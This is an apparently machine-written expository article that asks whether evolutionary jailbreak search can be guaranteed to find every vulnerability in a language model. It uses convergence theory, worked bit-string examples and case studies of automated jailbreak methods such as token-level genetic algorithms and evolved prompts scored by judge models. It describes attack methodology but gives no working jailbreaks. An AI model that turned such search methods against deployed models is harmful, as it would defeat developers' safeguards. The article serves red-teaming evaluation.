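# Can evolutionary search for jailbreaks be guaranteed to find every vulnerability?

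## Evolutionary jailbreak search and what the guarantee would mean

Evolutionary red-teaming tests an AI model for safety failures using prompts that a program improves over many rounds. In each round, the program varies the prompts, sends the variants to the model, scores the answers and keeps the prompts that scored best. The method comes from evolutionary computation, a family of optimization algorithms, and that field has theorems about when a search must succeed. Günter Rudolph proved in *Convergence Analysis of Canonical Genetic Algorithms* (1994) and later papers that, under certain conditions, an evolutionary search finds the best solution with probability one. Whether such a result could assure a developer that a search will find every way of making a model misbehave depends partly on those conditions and partly on what the guarantee means.

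### Jailbreaks and red-teaming

Developers train language models to refuse certain requests, and many add filters that screen inputs and outputs. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce output that this training or these filters should have prevented. Red-teaming is the search for inputs that make a model fail. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, say its main advantage over standard benchmarks is that a red team can adapt its inputs to the system it is testing. They also warn that a red team that finds nothing has not shown that the risk is low, and that results vary with who is on the team, its instructions and the number of attack rounds.

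The target model is the model under test together with its filters and sampling settings. The settings matter because most language models generate text partly at random, so the same prompt may produce a refusal on one try and a harmful answer on the next. A vulnerability is therefore a prompt, or a set of similar prompts, that makes the target model fail with at least a stated probability.

Testers automate the search because people write prompts slowly and tend to try what they already have in mind. In *Manifold of Failure*, Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) gave each of their search programs 15,000 queries per target model. A program needs a rule for choosing the next prompt. The usual rule in machine learning is to calculate the small change that most improves the result, but this often fails here because an outside tester sees only the model's replies and there is no halfway point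 between two words. An evolutionary algorithm can still work because it needs only a score for each candidate prompt.

Because that requirement is modest, the approach has spread well beyond chat models. *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI*, a survey of the field by Dong, Wang and colleagues (2026), sorts evolutionary attacks by target. Researchers have attacked predictive models, such as image classifiers, by evolving changes to a handful of pixels, distortions of recorded speech, and malware variants that still run but evade a detector. They attack generative models by evolving jailbreak prompts and the documents that some systems retrieve before answering. For agents, which act through software tools, some recent studies score the whole sequence of tool calls that a prompt triggers. The survey also covers evolved defences. Dong and colleagues concede that studies often change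 the representation, the score and the query budget together, which makes it hard to tell how much the evolution itself contributed.

### One generation, step by step

A word puzzle shows the mechanism without any harmful content. A computer stores a secret word, BREAD, and scores any five-letter string by the number of letters in the right place. The search space is all 11,881,376 such strings, and the search can use only the scores. Suppose its current population, the set of strings it is working with, consists of BROAD, which scores 4, and TREAT, which scores 3.

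These two are the parents. Recombination joins the first two letters of BROAD and the last three of TREAT to make BREAT. Mutation then gives each letter a one in five chance of being replaced by a random draw from the whole alphabet. This usually doesn't improve the string, but about once in 305 tries the final T becomes a D while the other letters stay the same, producing BREAD, which scores 5. If selection keeps the two best strings among parents and offspring, BREAD and BROAD become the parents of the next generation.

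Rudolph, in *Finite Markov Chain Results in Evolutionary Computation* (1998), describes the general algorithm in this order. A jailbreak search replaces the strings with prompts and the letter count with a score for the target model's answer. Munshi and colleagues, for example, have two language models rate each answer from 0 to 1 in ten categories of harm, and take the highest rating as the score. In the puzzle, every correct letter raises the score, which guides the search toward the word, but nothing ensures that prompts close to a jailbreak score higher than prompts far from one.

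### The vocabulary of the theorems

The next population depends only on the present one and on chance, which makes the search a Markov chain. With BROAD and TREAT in the population, for example, the odds for the next generation are the same no matter how long ago the pair arose. The simplest theorems also require those odds to stay fixed over time. A jailbreak search therefore needs a stationary target, a model whose response probabilities don't change during the search.

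The mutation kernel gives, for each pair of prompts, the probability that mutation turns the first into the second. In the puzzle, the chance that BREAT becomes BREAD is about 1 in 305, and the chance that it becomes a particular string that differs from it in all five places is about 1 in 37 billion.

A kernel is irreducible if mutation can lead from every prompt to every other in finitely many steps. Changing exactly one letter at a time meets this condition, since at most five changes can turn any five-letter string into any other. The kernel is not irreducible if mutation can only swap vowels for other vowels, because it can then turn BROAD into BREAD but never into BRAND.

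One-step reach is a stronger property, under which a single mutation can turn any prompt into any other with positive probability. The puzzle's original mutation rule has this property because of that one chance in 37 billion, but the rule that changes exactly one letter does not.

Elitism is a selection rule under which the best individual found so far always survives. Once found, BREAD stays in the population if selection keeps the best of parents and offspring, but the next round of mutation may spoil it if offspring replace all parents. A search visits the optimum if it produces the optimum at least once, and converges if the optimum then stays in the population. *Evolutionary Automata and Deep Evolutionary Computation* (2024) attributes reaching the optimum to sufficient reach and staying there to elitism. A visit is usually enough for a tester because, as Rudolph points out, practical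 programs keep a record of the best solution whatever happens to the population later.

The word "convergence" has misled specialists. *A New Scope and Domain Measure Comparison Method for Global Convergence Analysis* (Luo, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) describes two studies of particle swarm optimization, a related search method, that reached opposite conclusions about whether it converges to the optimum. One study had proved only that the best score settles at some value, which can happen at a mediocre solution.

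The hitting time is the number of steps until the search first produces a member of a given set. If BREAD first appears in generation 40, its hitting time is 40. For the set of all strings that end in D, the hitting time is 0, because BROAD was there at the start. In *Estimation of Hitting Time by Hitting Probability for Elitist Evolutionary Algorithms*, He, Chong and Yao (2025) give separate definitions for the probability that the hitting time is finite and for the average hitting time. The theorems on convergence concern the probability, but a tester with a deadline needs to know the average.

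### What "with probability one" promises

If each step of a search has a chance d of finding its target, whatever happened before, the chance of t failures in a row is (1 − d)^t, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − d)^t. *Convergence of Evolutionary Algorithms in General Search Spaces* (Rudolph, 1996) derives the same expression as a lower bound, where d is a minimum chance of success that holds from every population. With d = 0.01, the chance of success is 63% after 100 steps, about 95% after 300 and 99.996% after 1,000. Success "with probability one" means only that the chance of failure approaches zero as the number of steps grows, without reaching zero after any finite number of steps.

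Now let d be 10^−100. The search still succeeds with probability one in the limit, but reaching a 95% chance of success takes about 3/d steps, which is now 3 × 10^100. A machine that had made a billion attempts per second since the Big Bang would have made about 4 × 10^26 attempts. Its chance of having succeeded would be about 4 × 10^−74, so the guarantee is true but has no practical value.

It also matters that d stays fixed. If the chance of success is positive at every step but keeps shrinking, eventual success may not be guaranteed. For example, if the chance is 1/4 at the first step, 1/9 at the second, 1/16 at the third and so on, the search has a one-half probability of never succeeding. Luo and colleagues restate the general requirement, due to the mathematicians Solis and Wets, that the product of the failure chances over all steps must be zero.

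A search with a tiny d isn't necessarily slow, though, because d describes the worst case. In one version of the puzzle, the search holds a single string, mutates it at each step by the original rule and keeps the better of the old and new strings. The worst-case chance of 1 in 37 billion implies that this search finds BREAD within 37 billion steps on average. Tracking the search as its score rises, an approach that He and colleagues build on, gives a better estimate. With one letter wrong, the chance of an improvement is about 1 in 305 per step. With two wrong it is at least twice that, with three at least three times, and the average waits add up to less than 700 steps. If only BREAD earned a point, the search would do no better than blind guessing among nearly 12 million strings. The probability-one guarantee is the same in both versions, so a tester can't use it to tell which one they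 face.

### Four readings of the guarantee

The claim that evolutionary search "eventually reaches every vulnerability" can mean at least four things:

1. Best prompt: with probability one, the search eventually finds the highest-scoring prompt.
2. Any given vulnerability: pick one in advance, and with probability one the search eventually finds it.
3. All in finite time: with probability one, there comes a moment by which the search has found every vulnerability.
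4. All within budget: after a stated number of queries, the search has found every vulnerability with a stated probability.

A search can satisfy the best-prompt reading and still miss almost everything else. If mutation changes exactly one letter and selection keeps the better string, the search always finds BREAD, but from then on it tries only the 125 strings one letter away from BREAD. If the tester also cares about TRAIN, and the search did not try it before reaching BREAD, the search will never find it.

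A search that is guaranteed to find each vulnerability in finite time will also find all of them in finite time if there are finitely many, because the longest of those times is still finite. This doesn't hold for infinitely many separate vulnerabilities, because at any moment the search has submitted only finitely many prompts.

Finding every vulnerability also takes more steps than finding a single one. Suppose a model has fifty vulnerabilities and each has a 1% chance of turning up at every step. After 300 steps, the search has found any given one with 95% probability, yet on average two or three of the fifty are still missing. To find all fifty with 95% probability, the tester needs up to about 690 steps. Dong and colleagues describe two standard ways to measure a search: fix the budget and compare results, or fix the result and compare the budgets needed to reach it. Both are relevant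 to the budget reading of the guarantee, but no finite experiment can confirm a guarantee about what happens in the limit.

Each of the seven cases below, from bit strings to the prompt searches and evaluations of 2025 and 2026, is assessed for which of these four readings it supports.

### What counts as one vulnerability

Three of the four readings require a list of vulnerabilities, and there is no agreed way to make one. If each prompt counts as a separate vulnerability, which is the most literal approach, one underlying flaw can produce countless entries that differ only in ways a developer wouldn't care about, such as an extra comma.

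A family of similar prompts is a more natural unit. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) partly takes this approach by having expert annotators rate each vulnerability from 1 to 10 for breadth (how easily similar prompts trigger it), severity, novelty and reproducibility. But it is hard to decide where one family ends and the next begins. Munshi and colleagues use a grid. They place every prompt on two scales, one for how indirectly it makes its request and one for how much authority it claims, and divide the resulting square into 625 cells. Their archive keeps the best prompt found in each cell, and a cell counts as a vulnerability if its prompt scores above 0.5. They counted 370 vulnerabilities for the model Llama-3-8B, 146 for GPT-OSS-20B and none for GPT-5-Mini.

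These numbers depend heavily on how vulnerabilities are measured. Munshi and colleagues also describe the map of Llama-3-8B as "a single, massive attraction basin", so the same result could be counted as 370 vulnerabilities or as one. A finer grid could raise the count without any change in the model. The count of zero for GPT-5-Mini also depends on the threshold. Its scores peaked at exactly 0.50 and averaged 0.47, so a threshold of 0.4 would have counted much of its map as vulnerable.

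The coarsest way to count vulnerabilities is by kind of failure. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) describes a testing framework with more than a dozen vulnerability types, including privacy leaks and misinformation, and about seven thousand harmful test prompts from sixteen datasets. Counting by prompt instead would give a tester about seven thousand candidates to start with, before any mutation.

Software security has a working convention for this problem. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), which govern the public catalogue of software flaws, advise those who assign entries to consider whether two flaws are "Independently Fixable", and to treat conditions that cause a flaw only in combination as a single flaw. The test works poorly for language models, because retraining a model to resist one prompt can change its answers to many others. The rules also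 advise against counting the mere ability to bypass an inherently imperfect detection technique. Applied strictly, this advice would arguably exclude many jailbreaks that get past a filter.

The unit directly affects the odds, because a search is at least as likely to hit a set of prompts as any one prompt in it. A blind guess in the word puzzle finds BREAD once in nearly 12 million tries, but finds a string that ends in D once in 26. Counting by broad category can therefore make an infeasible search easy. However, a tester who counts this way can complete the list after a dozen or so successes, while thousands of other prompts of the same kinds still work.

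## Genetic algorithms on fixed-length strings: Rudolph's convergence theorems

Rudolph proved his theorems for genetic algorithms that search bit strings of a fixed length l. This setting removes much of the difficulty of counting vulnerabilities, because there are exactly 2^l strings, each has a single fixed score, and one evaluation reveals that score without error. Even so, Eiben and Rudolph remark in *Theory of Evolutionary Algorithms* that one cannot expect an unconditional guarantee that an evolutionary algorithm reaches an optimum.

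### The population as a Markov chain

The 1994 paper covers the canonical genetic algorithm, which repeatedly applies crossover (also called recombination), mutation and proportional selection to a population of n strings. Mutation flips each bit independently with a probability p strictly between 0 and 1. Selection then fills the next generation with n independent draws, in which a string's chance is its score divided by the population's total score. All scores must be positive, so every string has some chance of being drawn. In a population of two strings that score 3 and 1, for example, each draw picks the first with probability 3/4.

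Rudolph treats the whole population as the state of a Markov chain. A population of n strings of l bits can be written as a single string of nl bits, so the chain has 2^(nl) states. Each entry of the transition matrix P is the probability that one population produces another in one generation. P is the product CMS, where C, M and S are the matrices for crossover, mutation and selection. P is too large to write out for a practical algorithm, since even 50 strings of 20 bits allow 2^1000 populations, but the proof only has to establish which entries are greater than zero.

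Mutation can turn any population into any other. If the two differ in H of their nl bits, this happens with probability p^H (1 − p)^(nl − H), which is tiny when H is large but never zero, so every entry of M is positive. Crossover always produces some population, so each row of C has at least one positive entry, and every entry of CM is therefore positive. Selection preserves this because its n draws can always pick each string exactly once and in order, which leaves the population unchanged. Every entry of P is thus positive, so any population can turn into any other in a single generation.

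The restriction on p rules out p = 0, where there is no mutation, and p = 1, where mutation turns every string into its complement. Yeh (2026) notes in *A Finite Markov Chain Analysis of the Simplified Swarm Optimisation Update Rule* that, in the second case, the search in a related algorithm alternates between two strings.

### Why the plain algorithm does not converge

When all entries of P are positive, the expected time to get from any population to any other is finite, so the algorithm visits the optimum with probability one. But the probability of each population also tends to a positive limit that doesn't depend on the starting population. This includes populations without the optimum, so the probability that the current population contains the optimum tends to a limit below 1. The algorithm therefore does not converge by Rudolph's definition, which requires a limit of exactly 1.

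A very small population shows both effects. Take two strings of one bit each, where a 1 scores 3 and a 0 scores 1, and let mutation flip each bit with probability 0.1. (Crossover has nothing to do in strings this short.) There are two ways to get from two zeros to two ones: mutation flips both bits, with probability 0.01, or it flips just one of them, with probability 0.18, and selection then draws the new 1 twice, with probability 9/16. Together these make about 11%. The other entries follow in the same way:

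| Ones now | No ones next | One next | Two next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.1% | 6.8% | 11.1% |
| 1 | 14.1% | 30.8% | 55.1% |
| 2 | 2.1% | 6.8% | 91.1% |

A population that starts as two zeros first contains a 1 after fewer than six generations on average. In the long run, about 16% of generations still contain no 1, because even a population of two ones has a 2% chance of returning to two zeros in the next generation.

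The same thing happens at any size. In each generation, the algorithm has at least some fixed positive probability of losing the optimum if the population contains it, and of finding it if not. So with probability one, the algorithm finds and loses the optimum infinitely often.

*Convergence Analysis of Canonical Genetic Algorithms* left open whether stronger selection would solve the problem. *Linear analysis of genetic algorithms* shows that it does not for several common ways of rescaling the scores. As long as the mutation rate stays above some positive minimum, the long-run distribution still gives positive probability to every population whose members all have the same score, however low that score is.

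The result also weakened an older explanation of why genetic algorithms work. The schema theorem, which specialists once considered fundamental, gives a lower bound on the expected number of strings with a given above-average pattern in the next generation. Rudolph showed that the theorem does not imply convergence. Even if all n strings are already optimal, its bound for the next generation is less than n.

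### Keeping the best string

Rudolph's repair adds one extra string to the population, a "super individual" that takes no part in crossover, mutation or selection. After each generation, the algorithm replaces the super individual with the best string in the rest of the population if that string is better.

To analyse the enlarged chain, Rudolph sorts its states by the quality of the stored string, best first. The three genetic operations don't change the stored string, so they only move the chain within a group of states that share it. The comparison then either leaves the state as it is or moves the chain to a group with a better stored string. Within the top group, where the stored string is optimal, the population keeps changing according to the old matrix P, but the chain can't leave the group. From every other group, it can reach a better one. A standard theorem on matrices of this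 shape then implies that the probability of being outside the top group tends to zero.

In the example with two one-bit strings, if the search starts from two zeros, the chance that the algorithm has still not stored a 1 is about 2% after 20 generations and about 1 in 19,000 after 50. The population behaves as before and still loses its ones from time to time. Updating the stored string before selection instead of after it also works, and catches an optimum that selection would have discarded immediately.

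Convergence thus comes from what Rudolph calls "the algorithmic trick of keeping track of the best solution". A red team protects its best result in the same way when it logs its tests and their scores.

Elitist selection in the usual sense also keeps the best string in the population, where it continues to produce offspring. This changes which strings the search tries next, which Rudolph notes may help in some cases and hurt in others. Rudolph credits Eiben, Aarts and Van Hee (1991) with an earlier convergence proof for this kind of selection. They defined an abstract algorithm that covers both genetic algorithms and simulated annealing, a search method that sometimes accepts a worse solution, and found conditions under which the algorithm reaches an optimum with probability one.

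### Conditions on the operators

The 1994 proof covers one algorithm, with one kind of mutation and one kind of selection. In his 1998 survey, Rudolph replaces these particular operators with conditions that many algorithms can meet, following an approach that Eiben and his co-authors had begun. The conditions are:

- A1: any parent may pass through recombination unchanged, with at least some fixed positive probability.
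- A2: a finite path of mutations links every string to every other, and each step on it has at least some fixed positive probability.
- A2′: a single mutation can turn any string into any other, with at least some fixed positive probability.
- A3: every individual that competes for a place in the next generation may survive, with at least some fixed positive probability.
- A4: the best of the competitors survives with certainty.

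In the theorems' terms, A2 makes the mutation kernel irreducible and A2′ gives it one-step reach. A4 amounts to elitism only if parents compete with their offspring. If the offspring replace all the parents, A4 preserves the best offspring but not a parent that was better.

The visiting theorem holds that an algorithm that satisfies A1, A2 and A3 visits the optimum with probability one from any starting population. Its proof needs no matrices. Choose any parent, and a shortest path of mutations from it to an optimum. The parent passes through recombination unchanged with probability at least r (by A1), mutation takes the next step on the path with probability at least m (by A2), and the resulting offspring survives with probability at least s (by A3). One generation therefore advances one step along the path with probability at least rms. If k* steps are enough from every string, the search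 finds an optimum within k* generations with probability at least

d = (rms)^(k* − 1) × rm.

The last step needs no factor s, because producing the optimum already counts as visiting it. After k generations, the chance of failure is at most (1 − d) raised to the number of complete blocks of k* generations in k, which tends to zero as k grows.

In the word puzzle with the secret word BREAD, suppose a search holds one string, changes exactly one letter at each step and then tosses a fair coin to decide whether to keep the old string or the new one. Here r is 1, m is 1/125, s is 1/2 and k* is 5, so d is about 1 in 490 billion. The upper bound on the average wait is therefore 2.4 trillion steps. The actual average is about 12 million steps, roughly the number of five-letter strings.

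The theorem covers this search even though the search ignores the score. Conditions A1, A2 and A3 don't involve the score, and the proof doesn't depend on the target being the best string, so it works for any string. On a finite set of strings, the conditions therefore support every reading of the guarantee except the one that sets a budget. Because the proof is this general, it doesn't account for any help the search gets from its score.

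One-step reach supports the same readings without the other conditions. Under A2′, each offspring has at least a fixed chance of being any given string, regardless of its parents or later selection. Rudolph's survey therefore lets A2′ replace A1, A2 and A3 together. Rudolph's *Evolutionary Search for Minimal Elements in Partially Ordered Finite Sets* extends the same argument to searches that optimize several scores at once.

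To converge, the search must keep the optimum after finding it. It does so if A4 also holds and parents compete with their offspring. If selection chooses only among the offspring, the population keeps losing and regaining the optimum forever, even under A4, because mutation can always alter every copy of it in the same generation.

| Mutation | Selection | Visits the optimum? | Keeps it in the population? |
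|---|---|---|---|
| Path (A2), with A1 | Every competitor may survive (A3) | Yes | Not necessarily |
| Path (A2), with A1 | A3 and A4, parents compete | Yes | Yes |
| Path (A2), with A1 | Only the best survive, parents compete | Not necessarily | Yes, if found |
| One step (A2′) | Any rule | Yes | Not necessarily |
| One step (A2′) | A4, parents compete | Yes | Yes |
| One step (A2′) | Offspring only | Yes, infinitely often | No |

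Recombination contributes nothing to any of these guarantees. An algorithm with mutation and no recombination still visits the optimum, but one with ordinary recombination and no mutation may not. If every string in the population has a 0 in the first place, no exchange of pieces will ever put a 1 there. Rudolph discusses an apparent exception, due to Evans, that uses no mutation but protects two parents that are exact complements of each other. He calls this "a disguised method of permitting mutations", because the parents differ in every bit, so choosing each bit of the offspring at random from one or the other produces a completely random string.

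These results assume that the set of strings is finite and that the operators don't change over time. Prompts of unlimited length violate the first assumption and changing target models violate the second, so each case needs a separate argument.

### How greedy selection gets stuck

In the third row of the table, the guarantee fails even though mutation can reach every string, because selection is greedy, meaning that it keeps only the highest-scoring candidates. A search that holds one string and replaces it only with a better one is greedy, and so is a search that keeps the n best of all parents and offspring. Both break A3, since a low-scoring candidate has no chance of surviving against better ones. The path of mutations that A2 provides may pass through strings that score worse than the current one, and greedy selection rejects these every time mutation produces them.

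A larger population doesn't remove the problem. Once all n members are copies of the same string, recombining them only produces that string again, and if every single-bit change lowers the score, selection discards each mutant as it appears.

This is easy to miss in brief statements of the theorem. *Evolutionary Automata and Deep Evolutionary Computation*, for example, asserts convergence for elitist algorithms whose operators can reach any point of the search space. The theorem is correct if "reach" means in one mutation, but false for greedy selection if a path of several mutations also counts.

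The first of two direct remedies is to satisfy A3 and A4 together, which requires a population of at least two strings. The best string takes one place, and random selection that gives every candidate a chance fills the others. The search can then move through poor strings without losing its best result.

The second is one-step reach, which makes the obstacle irrelevant because mutation can jump over it. Researchers still use this remedy for algorithms Rudolph didn't consider. In simplified swarm optimisation, each variable of a solution copies a value from an earlier good solution, keeps its current value or takes a random one. The random option gives every solution a positive chance at every step, and Yeh uses this to prove convergence, as Rudolph did. In *Closed-Loop Generative Selection*, Fackeldey and Schütte (2026) study drug-discovery programs in which a generative model proposes molecules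 and then learns from the best of them. Because the model changes from round to round, the population alone isn't a Markov chain. Their proof still rests on elitism and a minimum probability for every possible proposal, which ensures that the search can't get permanently stuck however badly the model has learned. But the probabilities of all proposals add up to 1, so this minimum can't exceed one divided by the number of candidates, which is one in a trillion for a space of 10^12 molecules.

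### The trap function

A standard test problem shows how much time separates the two kinds of mutation from a useful guarantee. Rudolph (1997), in *Genetic algorithms*, defines a score that rewards zeros, except that the string of all ones scores highest. A string with i ones scores l − i if it contains at least one zero, and l + 1 if it contains none. For l = 5 the scores are:

| Number of ones | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
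|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |

This is a trap function because each improvement short of the optimum leads away from it. Suppose the search holds one string and keeps the better of that string and its mutant.

If mutation flips exactly one randomly chosen bit, the expected time to reach the optimum is infinite from every other starting string. From a string with l − 1 ones, the first mutation flips the last zero with probability 1/l. Any other flip creates another zero, which raises the score, and selection then prevents the search from returning. From a string with fewer ones, the search never reaches the optimum. The mutation kernel is nonetheless irreducible, since at most l flips connect any two strings.

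Suppose now that mutation flips each bit independently with probability 1/l. This rule has one-step reach, so the search finds the optimum with probability one. From the string of all zeros, however, selection rejects every mutant except the optimum, which mutation can produce only by flipping all l bits at once. That happens with probability (1/l)^l per step, so the expected time is l^l steps. For l = 20 this is about 10^26 steps, which would take more than three billion years at a billion steps per second. Listing all 1,048,576 strings at the same speed would take about a millisecond.

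The string of all zeros is the worst place to start, but a random start hardly helps. Rudolph calculates that the average time from a random string exceeds ((l + 1)/2)^l − 2^(−l), or about 2.7 × 10^20 steps for l = 20. This lower bound doesn't account for the search's tendency to move toward zeros. The search usually reaches the string of all zeros within a couple of hundred steps, and from there the average wait is the full 10^26 steps.

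According to *Analyzing Evolutionary Optimization in Noisy Environments* (2013), no other score with a single optimum is harder for this algorithm. *Evolutionary Algorithms and Submodular Functions* (2018) notes that the algorithm needs at most l^l steps on average for any score, and that some scores take a time of that order. Being able to reach any string in one step therefore guarantees a finite expected time on every problem, but the upper bound is far above the time needed to list all the strings.

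The average wait depends heavily on how the mutation rule spreads its probability. Suppose the rule first picks how many bits to flip, with each number from 0 to 20 equally likely, and then picks which bits at random. The jump from all zeros to all ones now has a probability of 1/21, so a search that starts from all zeros needs 21 steps on average instead of 10^26. For any score on 20 bits, the average wait is at most about 3.9 million steps, because the least likely jump, to a particular string that differs in ten places, has a probability of about 1 in 3.9 million. The probability-one guarantee is the same as with independent flips, but the worst-case average wait is shorter by a factor of more than 10^19, though it is still nearly four times the size of the search space.

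Changing selection can help as much as changing mutation. *Frequency Fitness Assignment* (2020) tests an algorithm that favours strings whose scores have come up rarely so far, whether high or low. The trap function is the simple task of counting correct bits with its scores relabelled, and relabelling doesn't affect a rule based only on how often each score occurs. In 3,333 runs on the trap, the algorithm took almost exactly as long as on the simple task.

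### Why the general bound leads back to random search

A tester would like to know how many generations are enough to find an optimum with a given level of confidence. In *Stopping criteria for finite length genetic algorithms*, Aytug and Koehler (1996) derived a bound that holds for any score function. It is the number of generations that ensures, at the chosen confidence level, that the algorithm has seen every possible population and therefore an optimum. *New stopping criterion for genetic algorithms* (2000) calls this bound loose and derives a tighter one.

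In his 1998 survey, Rudolph objects that the 1996 bound is trivial because it ignores the function the algorithm is meant to maximise. Tuning the algorithm to minimise the bound produces pure random search with a population of one, and the required number of iterations still grows exponentially with string length.

A later and simpler bound shows why. Studniarski (2009), in *Stopping criteria for a general model of genetic algorithm*, considers a population of n strings over t generations. If at least g strings are optimal, and if mutation turns any string into any other with probability at least b, then the chance of having found an optimum is at least

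1 − (1 − gb)^(nt).

Mutation affects the bound through b, but selection and recombination don't affect it. The bound depends on n and t only through their product, the total number of strings tested, so a larger population has no advantage over a longer run. If mutation flips each bit with a probability p below 1/2, then b is p^l. For 20 bits, a single optimum and 95% confidence, the bound requires about 3 × 10^26 tests at the usual rate p = 1/20. Raising p improves the bound, and the requirement falls to about 3.1 million tests as p approaches 1/2. But at p = 1/2, each bit of the offspring is equally likely to be 0 or 1, regardless of the parent.

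A better calculation cannot remove this difficulty, because a bound for all score functions must also cover those that give the search no guidance. In a needle function, one string is optimal and all others score the same, as in the word puzzle where only BREAD earns a point. Yeh shows that the general bound for simplified swarm optimisation is exact on needle functions, for one setting of the algorithm and a suitable start.

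Tuning for the worst case also makes the search much slower on easier problems. If the score simply counts the ones in a string of 20 bits, then by Rudolph's 1997 bound a search with flip rate 1/20 needs at most 217 steps on average, whereas coin tosses (a flip rate of 1/2) need about a million. Other high rates are also harmful because they keep damaging bits that are already correct. Yeh proves that this damage sets a minimum on the average number of tests for every score function with a single optimum. With a fixed flip rate of 5% per bit, the search needs at least 27 tests on average for strings of 64 bits, but at least 140 billion for strings of 500 bits, unless it starts at the optimum. To keep the search efficient on long strings, the rate must fall roughly in proportion to 1/l, but such low rates also make the wait on the trap so long.

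A tester who already understands a problem can set a useful budget for it. Rudolph explains how to derive one from an upper bound on the average hitting time. A run that lasts twice that bound fails with probability at most 1/2, so the probability that twenty independent runs all fail is below one in a million. For the task of counting ones in 20 bits, the twenty runs take about 8,700 tests, far fewer than the million strings in the space. On the trap function, the same 8,700 tests would almost certainly find only the string of all zeros. The guarantee would not hold there because the assumed bound on the average hitting time is false.

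Knowing that there are many targets also reduces the number of tests. If the tester knew in advance that at least 1,000 of the 1,048,576 strings were jailbreaks, Studniarski's formula would reduce the number of random tests needed to find one from 3.1 million to about 3,100. To find all of them without knowing where they are, the tester has to cover the whole space, which takes about 17.7 million random tests for 95% confidence. Testing each string once takes only 1,048,576 tests and is certain to find every jailbreak. Rudolph had already pointed out in 1994 that because a finite search space can be enumerated in finite time, a proof of convergence has no practical interest in itself, and that it is more useful to ask how long the algorithm takes.

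## Prompts as token strings, of fixed and of unlimited length

Language models process text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. A prompt is a string like those in Rudolph's theorems, except that each position holds one of perhaps 100,000 tokens instead of a bit. The theorems apply with few changes if all prompts have the same length, but some of the guarantees fail if prompts can have any length, because there are then infinitely many of them.

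### An early token-level search

In *Open Sesame! Universal Black-Box Jailbreaking of Large Language Models*, Lapid, Langberg and Sipper (2023) ran a genetic algorithm directly on strings of tokens. To their knowledge, it was the first automated method that needed only the model's replies and produced a single string that worked with many requests. It is now mainly of historical interest, but its simple structure makes it easy to check against the theorems.

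All strings in a run have the same length (20, 40 or 60 tokens), so the search space is finite. Mutation can insert any token in the vocabulary. The paper's text describes a mutation that replaces one randomly chosen token, which makes the kernel irreducible but does not give it one-step reach. However, an illustration in the paper shows mutation replacing tokens at several positions. If mutation can replace every token in the string at once, the kernel does have one-step reach.

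The best fifth of the population survives unchanged, and offspring fill the other places regardless of their scores. Each parent is chosen by comparing two randomly drawn strings and taking the higher scorer. Even the lowest-scoring string can become a parent, because mutation can produce two copies of it in the same generation, and if they are drawn against each other, one of them is chosen. This has a tiny but positive probability, so a search that ran forever could follow paths through poor strings and would visit every string of the chosen length with probability one, even if mutation changed only one token at a time.

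The search is less certain to keep the best string. Each score is an average over 50 requests, sampled at random in each generation, so a string can rank high or low by luck. Suppose one string works with 90% of requests and another with 80%. If the algorithm tests each on its own sample of 50 and counts successes, the worse string comes out ahead about 6% of the time. Elitism then preserves the string that scored best on the latest sample, which may not be the one with the best average over all requests.

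Each run lasted 100 generations with a population of 10, 20 or 30, so it tested at most 3,000 strings. The resulting strings still worked with more than 90% of the requests held out from the search, on two small open models of the time, Vicuna-7b and LLaMA2-7b-chat. Lapid and colleagues judged success by looking for set phrases in the replies, a crude measure. A theorem about infinitely long runs can't explain success after so few tests. Either working strings were very common, or the score led the search toward them.

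Later methods have moved away from random tokens. Dong and colleagues describe searches that evolve readable text, score prompts for preserving a request's meaning as well as for success, and use language models to make the variations. Lapid and colleagues acknowledged that a filter for improbable text might catch their strings, which make no linguistic sense, and readable prompts address this weakness.

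### The odds of finding one particular string

Suppose that the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and every string has 20 positions. There are then 100,000^20 = 10^100 possible strings. Suppose also that mutation replaces the token at each position with probability 1/20, drawing the new one at random from the other 99,999. If the parent differs from a given string in all 20 places, one mutation produces that string with probability

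(1/20 × 1/99,999)^20 ≈ 10^−126.

A blind guess succeeds with probability 10^−100, so in the worst case mutation is about 10^26 times less likely to succeed. That factor is 20^20, which is also the average wait on the 20-bit trap function. Blind guessing is hopeless too, as the earlier example with d = 10^−100 showed.

Mutation is much more likely to produce a string close to the parent. If only one token is wrong, mutation corrects it and leaves the rest unchanged about once in 5.3 million tries. If the score rises with every correct token, a search that keeps the better of parent and offspring finds the whole string in at most about 19 million steps on average. As in the word puzzle, the worst-case probability does not reflect this.

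Guessing also becomes practical if about one string in a thousand is a jailbreak, since 3,000 random strings then include at least one with 95% probability. But there would then be 10^97 jailbreaks of this length, which is too many to list.

Even a complete list of the 20-token jailbreaks would not show whether any 21-token prompt works, and there are 100,000 times as many 21-token prompts as 20-token ones. Failing to find short jailbreaks is no evidence about prompts that need more room, such as a long story or a conversation. Lapid and colleagues restrict their search further by varying only the string added to the request, not the request itself.

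### A theorem for any search space

To cover prompts of every length, mutation must be able to insert and delete tokens. The search space is then infinite, and the proofs for bit strings no longer apply. In his 1996 paper, Rudolph proved a theorem that works in any search space. Let A be a target set of populations, and let K(x, A) be the probability that one generation takes the search from population x into A. Suppose that, for some d > 0:

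- K(x, A) ≥ d for every population x outside A
- K(x, A) = 1 for every population x in A, so the search never leaves A.

Then, from any starting population, the probability that the search is in A after t generations is at least 1 − (1 − d)^t.

The proof extends the earlier calculation for repeated attempts. Each generation multiplies the probability of still being outside A by 1 − d or less, because a search outside A enters it with probability at least d, and a search inside A stays there. This argument does not depend on the size of the space. The failure probabilities over all generations, counting the start, add up to at most 1/d, so the average wait is at most 1/d generations.

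Elitism satisfies the second condition if A is the set of populations that contain a best solution. For any other vulnerability, a log of tested prompts satisfies it if the log counts as part of the search's state. A can then be the set of states whose log contains the vulnerability, and the search never leaves A because it never deletes a log entry.

Rudolph applies the theorem to solutions whose score is within a chosen margin of the best. This is usually necessary for continuous quantities, because the probability of hitting one exact point is zero. Prompts of unlimited length also need the margin, because there may be no best prompt. If a prompt of n tokens scores 1 − 1/n, for example, a longer prompt always scores higher. A search can't find a best prompt in that case, but it can find one that scores above 0.99.

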